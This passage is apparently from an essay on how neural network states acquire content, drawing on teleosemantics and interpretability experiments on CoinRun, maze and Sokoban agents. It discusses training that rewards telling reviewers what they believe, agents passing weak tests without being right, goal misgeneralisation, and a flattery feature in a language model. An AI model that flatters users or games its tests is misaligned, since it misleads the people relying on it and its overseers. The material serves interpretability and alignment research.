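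This seems right only when the reviewers know the facts. Suppose they are right about 90 questions out of 100 and share a popular mistake about the other ten. A model that always tells the truth gets their approval 90 times, while one that tells them what they believe gets it all 100 times, so training favours the second. The frog's history was different, because a pellet did not feed a frog however much it looked like a fly. In training, a false answer that satisfied the reviewers was rewarded as much as a true one. If we follow Millikan and ask what had to be true for the behaviour to succeed, the answer is that the reviewers approve, or even that the reward model gives a high score.

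We can still say that truth is part of the explanation. If the facts had been different, a careful reviewer would have preferred a different answer, so truth helped cause the reward for the questions she could check. But then both truth and approval explain why the model answers as it does, and we have to choose between two descriptions of the same history, as we did with *food* and *small, dark, moving thing*.

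Engineers can also replace the reviewers with an automatic check, such as comparing the model's answer to a sum with the known answer, or running tests on a program it has written. Nobody's opinion affects whether the program passes. But training then rewards passing the tests, which a bad program can do if the tests are poor, so it rewards being right only about what the tests measure. Some agents learn to pursue a substitute for the goal their trainers intended.

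Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a model could get a standard of truth without any of this later training. If a prompt pairs several colour words with the numbers computers use for those colours, a large model can often supply the numbers for a new word. The model's weights stay the same, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this amounts to learning and gives the model a temporary function, which it performs well only if its numbers fit the colour. They also discuss a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The best way to predict the moves is to learn the rules, so they think the network may acquire the function of predicting legal moves. But the rules mattered to the loss only because the recorded players followed them. If players had often made a certain illegal move, training would have rewarded the network for predicting it.

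### Geography or word patterns

We can know what counts as a good answer without knowing what the states that produce it are about. A model could work out which city is Poland's capital and from that predict that most people will write "Warsaw", or it could make the same prediction from how often the words "Poland" and "Warsaw" occur together.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained only on text can have states about Poland. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, but can think about it because they have learned of it from others. In their view, a language model is one more link in this chain of testimony. Williams is less sure that text carries the right information, because people so often write about things that are absent, false or fictional.

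Williams looks instead at *structural correspondences*, in which relations among a system's inner states match relations among things outside it. For example, prompts that mention similar colours tend to produce similar patterns of activity in language models. Such matches are easy to find, and some are accidents. The distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog. Williams therefore requires that the network's later processing depend on the relation among its states, and that the network succeed because that relation matches the one among the outside things.

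There is some evidence for the first requirement. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model names Poland's capital, certain layers add a list of numbers to its internal state. Without this step, the model would output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers to a state for China, the model produced "Beijing". However, this kind of intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often only moved the right city up the model's list of likely answers.

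The second requirement is harder to test, because the world's geography and the patterns in people's writing mostly agree. They may differ for Australia, if people mention it with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Williams proposes altering a network's states to match the real capitals more closely, then altering them to match the word patterns more closely, and seeing which change improves the network's answers more. Better answers would be more probable ones for a pre-trained model and truer ones for a model trained with human feedback.

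Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They used probes to find how two models' states varied with the latitude and longitude of cities. When they pushed a city's state away from its correct position, the models became worse at identifying the city's country. But the researchers scored the answers for truth, although both models had learned only to predict text. They also didn't compare how well the states matched word patterns, so the models may not have been using geography.

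Williams's proposal has the odd consequence that two networks could respond in exactly the same way to every alteration, yet have states with different contents because their training rewarded different things.

### Copied, distilled and accidental networks

Engineers can copy a network's weights and run the copy on a thousand machines. History-based theories can accommodate this, because the copies descend from the original and the feedback that shaped the original also explains why the copies behave as they do. Copying also brings back the competition that gradient descent lacked, since companies run more copies of the models that people use and retire the others. But this competition favours whatever keeps customers, which may not be the truth.

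*Distillation* raises a harder question. Engineers train a small network, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger one, the teacher, gives to each word. Suppose the teacher wrongly gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 as the capital of Australia, and "Canberra" 0.2. A common loss for the student is

$$L = -\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}} \ln p_i^{\text{student}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.8 and "Canberra" 0.2. The student's cross-entropy loss is 0.50 if it gives the same probabilities and 1.33 if it reverses them, so its loss is higher when it is closer to the truth. If we apply Williams's argument strictly, the student's task is to agree with the teacher, even if human feedback made telling the truth part of the teacher's task.

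Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the student learned about Australia from the teacher, as a child might at school. A child who repeats her teacher's mistake is still wrong about Australia, even if she gets full marks. This is a good reason to say that the student's states are about Australia. It is less clear that the student's *training* makes its answer a mistake, because a child also uses what she learns for things other than pleasing her teacher, such as planning a trip.

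A random number generator could happen to produce exactly the weights of a trained network. For a million weights of 16 bits each, the chance is $2^{-16{,}000{,}000}$, so the case is as unrealistic as Swampman. On Millikan's theory, the accidental network has no states with content. On Shea's, it has none at first but could acquire some once its behaviour has stabilised. Learning may never stabilise it, because engineers usually fix a network's weights before people use it. But if people kept the network running because its answers were useful, those answers would have helped it to persist, which Shea also counts as stabilisation. The network could then gain content without any change in its weights.

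| Network | Selected functions, if training counts as selection | Shea's theory | Present information and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | same content as the original | same content as the original | same content, in the same surroundings |
| Distilled student | content tied to agreeing with the teacher | content tied to agreeing with the teacher, at least at first | depends on how the student works inside |
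| Accidental twin | none | none until its behaviour stabilises | same content as the original, in the same surroundings |

An interpreter who wants to predict what a network will do does not need to know whether it is the original or the accidental twin, because both respond identically to every prompt, probe and intervention. Both also use the same states to name capital cities. It matters more to her whether a network is a distilled student, because a student may produce its teacher's answers in a different way.

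If Poland moved its capital, the network's history could still determine whether answering "Warsaw" was a mistake by the network's own standard. But the interpreter can also judge whether the answer is true, which is what most users want to know. A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that content may depend on facts that make no difference to predictions, just as a banknote's authenticity does. This position is consistent, but it implies that no experiment on the two networks could support it.

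### Combining information with use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks interpreters to list what a system takes to be true and what it is aiming at, moment by moment. Knowing that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't show whether the system is representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. To find a state's content, he recommends looking at both what causes the state and what it does. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when there are cats, and the system uses it to represent cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats.

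Chalmers does not think either condition is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those, but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has. The common methods for studying networks also tend to rely on one condition or the other. A probe finds information, while *causal tracing* finds use by disrupting a network's states and then restoring some of them to see which ones bring back the original answer. Researchers traced a language model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" to a middle layer, then edited that layer so that the completion became "Rome". The edited model's output also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", which suggests that the edit had not given the model a general belief about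 where the tower is.

The Othello network is a better example of the two methods used together. Researchers trained a probe to read from the network's activity whether there was a black piece on a given square. When they altered the activity so that the probe's output changed to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, and that evidence doesn't depend on how the network got its weights. Chalmers does allow an interpreter to use a system's history, and mentions that the relevant information may be what a state carried during training. But he also thinks all mental states have *narrow content*, which depends only on what is inside the system, so the accidental twin would share it with the original.

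Another of Chalmers's examples suggests that information and use together might not be enough. Researchers found a feature in a language model that is active when the model flatters people. Suppose that strengthening the feature also makes the model flatter them more. The feature then carries information about flattery and is used to produce it. But someone can flatter you without having the concept of flattery, and Chalmers says the feature may be more like a character trait. He could reply that use requires behaviour *directed at* flattery, such as looking for examples of it, and that flattering somebody is not directed at flattery. But saying that behaviour is directed at something seems to assume some of the content we are trying to explain.

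### Whether content needs an organised system first

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, finds a similar assumption in teleosemantics. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no content. But in teleosemantics a state has content only if selection favoured it for guiding behaviour in the right way, so the organism must already have some organisation that uses such states. Wu asks how any system first came to have this organisation, and compares answering with teleosemantics to using genetic replication to explain the first replicator. Calling the organisation innate raises the same question about the organism's ancestors.

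The beavers' signalling game suggests an answer, because selection could favour pairs of rules that worked together before a slap meant anything. Similarly, in a new network with random weights, the later layers do arithmetic on whatever the earlier ones produce, and gradient descent adjusts both until the earlier layers' output helps the later ones. Training can begin without any later layer treating a state as a representation.

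Wu would probably say that this explains only *statistical encoding*, in which a state follows patterns in the data but the system doesn't use it for what it is about. Wu requires that when a content-bearing state is wrong, the failure is "recognized within the system's own organization". This is stricter than Millikan's view, on which a frog can be wrong about a pellet without ever finding out. Wu denies that the standard is too high, arguing that these theories are themselves meant to explain such states. They do seem meant to explain how a state can be wrong, but not how a system recognises its errors.

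Wu illustrates the difference with language models, citing studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did well when familiar word patterns led to the right answer and worse when they didn't. Wu does not claim this proves that the models have no states with content, and the results may not hold for newer models. We would also expect these results from a system that has content but reasons badly with it.

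### When different networks agree

We might not need a theory of content if all good networks ended up with the same inner states. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks' representations become more alike as the networks improve because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. To test it, researchers compare which inputs two networks treat as similar. For example, both might treat a dog as more like a wolf than like a teapot, even if their activity has nothing else in common.

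Landau and Keren object that this kind of agreement can't establish what the networks' states are about. Two networks could agree perfectly while both classify horses as dogs, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who proved that larger networks offer more chances for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained. Landau and Keren recommend identifying the states that carry content, finding out which other parts of the network use them, and asking how those states help the network succeed at a particular task.

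A defender of the hypothesis could point to similarities between networks trained only on text and networks trained only on images. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study by Li and colleagues that found such similarities between 12 language models and 14 image models. The image models can't have got their structure from word patterns, so if the match isn't accidental, the best explanation may well be that writers and photographers were recording the same world. This is some evidence about where the structure came from, but it doesn't show that either kind of network uses it. A language model whose states match the map of Europe might still produce "Warsaw" because people often write it next to "Poland".

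## Experiments on policies learned from reward

Researchers have tested ideas about content on small networks that learned to play video games by *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that makes actions more probable if they lead to reward. A programmer can change almost any part of a game independently of the rest, such as by moving a wall or removing the player from the level, whereas it is hard to separate the geography of Europe from what people write about it. The reward function is a few lines of code. Researchers can also read every number inside the network while it plays, change one of them, and run the same level again.

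### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Touching the coin finished the level and earned 10 points, which was the only way to score. The trained agents played well. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to achieve something other than what earned it reward.

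Counting coins alone can't measure this, because an agent that runs to the end of a level will bump into many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023), which proposes a remedy, reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that shows how often to expect a coin in passing. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agents hit it slightly more often than that, so the coin may have had some small influence on them.

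During training, the coin and the end of the level were worth exactly the same. Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ be a reward of 10 for touching the coin, and let $R_{\text{end}}$ be a reward of 10 for reaching the end. In every training level, an agent earns both at the same moment or neither, so for any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[R_{\text{coin}} \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[R_{\text{end}} \mid \pi]$$

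If the programmer had rewarded reaching the end instead of reaching the coin, the training program would have made the same changes to the network's weights, so the rewards can't explain why the agents learned to run to the end rather than to the coin. The explanation must lie in what such networks learn most easily, and an agent can run to the right without being able to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitutes that are simpler to detect than the real source of reward, or that appear more often.

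A small difference in reward is enough to change the result. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better with moved coins if just 2% of their training levels had a randomly placed coin. If an agent that only runs to the right misses 41% of such coins, it loses an average of $0.02 \times 0.41 \times 10 \approx 0.08$ points per level, out of a possible 10. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the coin was always somewhere in the last fifth of the level during training. The agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

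The original training levels are like Fodor's pond, where every small, dark, moving thing was a fly. Sober replied that selection is for whichever property caused the success, and CoinRun's program shows which property that was: it rewards the player for touching the coin, not for reaching the wall. So if training gives a network's states functions at all, there is a good case that these agents' states have the function of getting them to coins. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim could say that the state that keeps an agent running means *the coin is to the right*, and that it is false when the coin is elsewhere. This is consistent, but it implies that an agent that has just passed a coin in plain view still represents the coin as being to its right. Interpreting the state as *keep going right* better predicts what the agent will do next.

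### The actor and the critic

"The end of the level" could mean the far right or the wall there. To test which one the agents were heading for, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through it. The agents reached the wall 114 times, and every time they ran straight through and kept going.

However, the wall did affect another part of the network. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. They share most of their layers. The researchers gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When an agent ran through the permeable wall, the critic's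 estimate was highest just before the agent reached it.

This network therefore has at least two candidate goals. The actor tends to move right, while the critic's estimates depend on the wall. The program rewarded neither, and the same rewards shaped both parts of the network. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to use the whole agent's goal to assign contents to its parts. Defining that goal as whatever the actor pursues, because the actor controls the moves, would give the wrong content for the critic.

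An agent that always runs right might be following a habit rather than pursuing a goal. Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for this, which compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule. They tried the test on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led to the goal's former location, it gave a probability of over 99.9% that a goal-seeker had produced them. For paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point, it gave about 7%. But the result depends on which goals and rules the researcher includes. The possible goals were squares on the grid, while the rules could respond only to what was directly in front of the agent. A rule that also used the agent's position might have explained a path to the old goal just as well.

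In another of their experiments, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always useful for getting reward. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to pick up every key before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which favoured having descendants but produced people who tend to care more about food and love.

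### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the inside of one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. The network could get most of the way by heading for the corner, but it then had to find the cheese within the block.

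Mini and colleagues tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner. The network went to the cheese in about 71% of them. The researchers could predict whether it would do so with 82% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which still made a difference after they controlled for the number of steps. This would be odd if the network were comparing the effort of the two trips, because it can't walk through walls.

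A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. To test whether the network used them, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers from a different maze. The network's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

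The second figure is an important control. Erasing the channels might have shown that they affect the choice, but not that this effect depends on where the cheese is. Since 11% is more than zero, the channels must also have some influence unrelated to the cheese's location.

The researchers then changed one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to +5.5, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how reliably they could redirect it, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and calculated a typical probability for each step of the direct path there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of walking straight to a target ten steps away is only about 3%. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more reliably, so it must also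 track cheese in other ways that the researchers had not found.

We could read a high value in one of these channels as a report, *the cheese is here*, or as a command, *go here*. Two results seem to favour the report. First, the network sometimes ignored the place the researchers had edited, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the signal seems to be one influence on its choice rather than a command. Second, the researchers measured how the presence of cheese changed the layer's activity. Subtracting this change made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it a second time did not make it more likely. We would expect the second addition to have an effect if the pattern measured how strongly to pursue cheese, but not if it meant that there is cheese in a certain place. However, the later layers may already have been responding as strongly as they could.

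We can't tell from either result whether the channels track cheese or a patch of the same colour, because all the cheese in these mazes looks alike. Colour is a real possibility. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

### Plans for pushing boxes

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible. Agents with a certain design play this game well, and do better if they have to stand still for a few steps before their first move. They seem to be planning, but they have no built-in model of the game and might just have learned a complicated set of habits.

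Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these agents. They trained one set of probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square of the board, and another to predict the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. The probes answer "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never" from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network stores for the square. The board doesn't show these answers, since they depend on what the agent does later.

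The right answer for most squares is "never". If this is true of 90% of squares, a probe that always answers "never" will be right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore scored each of the five answers separately and took the average. On this measure, the same probe gets about 0.95 for "never" and zero for each direction, for an average of 0.19. They also trained probes on the board itself, to check whether a probe could work out the agent's future moves without the network. These probes did far worse than the ones that read the network.

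The probes also let the researchers watch a plan develop. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions became more accurate, and routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The researchers also tested levels in which the obvious first push blocked a corridor that the agent would need later. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent could solve at least half of these levels without standing still first, but when it was 14 squares long, the agent needed to stand still for three steps to do so. This makes sense if the plan has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

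Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these plans by building levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. For each possible answer, a probe has a list of 32 weights, and adding these weights to the network's numbers for a square makes the probe more likely to give that answer. They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random weights of about the same size.

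| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than random weights in every case, and the agent still solved the levels, so the edits had not simply broken it. But the random weights also worked surprisingly often, so the 56.2% success rate for the box's route is much less impressive than it would look without that control.

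Bush and colleagues took 200 levels that the agent could solve only with extra time, and tried to help it by editing its plan instead. This often worked. But editing only the planned push of a box in layer 2 worked no better than using random weights, even though probes could read planned pushes from that layer about as well as from the others. The researchers suggest that the agent checks for conflicts between its plans in or just after this layer.

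*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the findings about planning into claims that researchers can check separately. One is that the probes predict several steps ahead, and another is that the agent revises a plan when its route turns out to be blocked. Separating these claims is useful because the evidence for the first is stronger. Bush and colleagues measured the accuracy of the probes over a thousand episodes, but their evidence that the agent revises bad plans comes largely from individual examples.

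### A preference for short routes without a measure of length

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found plans in another Sokoban agent of the same design without relying on probes. They examined all 96 of its channels and identified 59 that store parts of a route. In one, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the route channels, which reduced it by 41.3%.

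The researchers then worked out from the network's weights how it builds a route. Some weights copy a high value onto the next square in the channel's direction, and others let a route turn a corner. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and remove it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The researchers tested a prediction from this explanation by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4. As predicted, the agent solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

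The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in the game and takes short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no measure of length or penalty in its route channels. An observer who knew about the penalty and saw these routes would probably have expected the agent's plans to include one. The agent prefers shorter routes because it finishes planning them sooner. Suppose a route grows by two squares at each end every time the network updates its plan. A route of eight squares will join up after two updates, and one of 12 squares after three, by which time the shorter one may have suppressed it. The researchers used this discovery to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They suspect the critic does keep track of length, perhaps by counting the squares in the plan.

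The optimality explanation was correct about the agent's behaviour, because the agent takes short routes and they earn more reward. But anyone who used it to guess what the route channels represent would have been wrong about length.

It is also unclear what a high value in one of these channels means. It could be a forecast, *a box will go right from here*, or an instruction, *push it right*. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the values also resemble estimates of how good each move would be. When a box has two equally good routes, the network at first has high values along both, which can't both be true as forecasts. Bush and colleagues also found that their network made plans for boards from which they had removed the agent, leaving nobody to push the boxes. The reading *this is part of a route to a target* would fit both cases. But once one route has suppressed the other, the forecast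 and the instruction fit just as well.

### Why an accurate probe is not enough

Suppose one channel in a network controls whether the agent turns left, and another copies it but affects nothing. A probe can predict the agent's next turn perfectly from the copy. If we edit the copy, the probe's output will change, but the agent will still turn the same way. The copy carries information about the turn that the agent doesn't use.

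Probes often draw on both kinds of channel at once. Imagine a probe that gives equal weight to $n$ channels, only one of which affects behaviour. If we use the probe's weights to make an edit of total size $L$, the channel that matters changes by only

$$\frac{L}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When an edit is spread over one useful channel and eight copies, the useful channel changes a third as much as it would if we had edited it alone. Something like this seems to have happened in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change an agent's next move by editing the channels that store its own route, and succeeded 53.2% of the time. They succeeded only 20.7% of the time when they used a probe for the agent's route instead. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the route. For the routes of boxes, the difference was much smaller, with success rates of 86.3%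 for the channels and 82.5% for the probe.

These agents carry two sets of numbers from each step to the next, and Bush and colleagues trained their probes on one of them, the cell state. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much their own agent depends on each set. When they replaced the carried-over cell state with its average, performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the other set, the agent solved no levels. The two sets look very similar, so a probe might well be equally effective on either.

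Interventions can be misleading too. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common ways of editing a network often push its states outside their natural range, so its behaviour after an edit may reveal little about how it normally works. Bush and colleagues found that their edits succeeded less often when they were too strong, and thought this was because the edits pushed states outside that range. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) adds that in language models the effect of an edit depends heavily on its strength, the layer and the prompt. An edit may produce the behaviour we want without changing the computation behind the original behaviour.

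A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. When an edit to layer 2 of the Sokoban agent has no effect, that layer may contain an unused copy of the information. Or the network may use that information, and a later layer may have corrected the edit.

### Six steps for an interpreter

These experiments suggest a method for finding out what a state in a trained network represents:

1. State exactly what the training rewarded.
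2. List the contents that would have earned the same reward.
3. Build situations in which those contents lead to different behaviour.
4. Find an internal state that might have one of the contents.
5. Change that state and see whether behaviour changes as the content predicts.
6. Report which contents the results have not excluded.

In CoinRun, agents were trained with a reward for touching a coin that was always beside the wall at the right-hand end. What guides them could therefore be the coin, the wall or the direction *right*, among other candidates. The network's design rules out some others. The agents have no memory and respond only to the current image, so *away from where I started* is possible only if the image shows where they started.

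The third step needs at least two new situations, because moving the coin does not separate the wall from the direction.

| What guides the actor | Coin halfway along the level | Permeable wall at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin, wherever it is |
| The wall | runs past the coin | stops at the wall or returns to it |
| The direction *right* | runs past the coin | runs through the wall |
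| What the agents did | generally ran past the coin | ran through the wall every time |

Langosco and colleagues' work on the actor stops before the fourth step. For that step, an interpreter could train a probe to read the coin's position from the layers that the actor uses. She should train it on levels where the coin has been moved. In the original levels the coin is always beside the wall, so a probe could get a perfect score by finding the wall, just as the agents got a perfect score without looking for the coin. She should also compare the probe with one that reads only the screen.

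If the probe works, she could carry out the fifth step with the method that Mini and colleagues used in the maze. She would take two levels that differ only in whether the coin is on the ground or on a ledge, and copy the candidate state from one to the other. As a control, she would copy it from a level with the coin in the same place. Copying states that the network produces by itself should help keep the edit within a natural range, though a copied state can still be out of place among the network's other states. If the agent jumps for a ledge with no coin on it, the actor uses the state to find coins. If it runs on as before, the state may carry information about the coin that the actor doesn't use. She should then repeat the test with states that track the wall, or how much of the level lies ahead.

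The behaviour of these agents is already strong evidence that neither the coin nor the wall is the actor's main guide. It doesn't exclude a slight pull towards coins, which might explain why the agents missed slightly fewer coins than they would have if the coins had been invisible. It also doesn't show whether the actor is guided by *right* or by *towards open space*. An interpreter could test this by starting the agent at the right-hand end of a level that runs to the left. If *right* guides the actor, the agent should stay pressed against the wall.

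Even that test would not rule out that the agent is looking for a coin, cannot recognise one, and assumes that coins are always further to the right. Such an agent would behave exactly like one guided by *right* in every level anyone could build. An interpreter might still prefer the coin description if she found a state inside the network that stood for a coin's supposed position and could make the agent turn round by changing it. But if changing that state only ever reverses the agent's direction, *right* would describe the state just as well.
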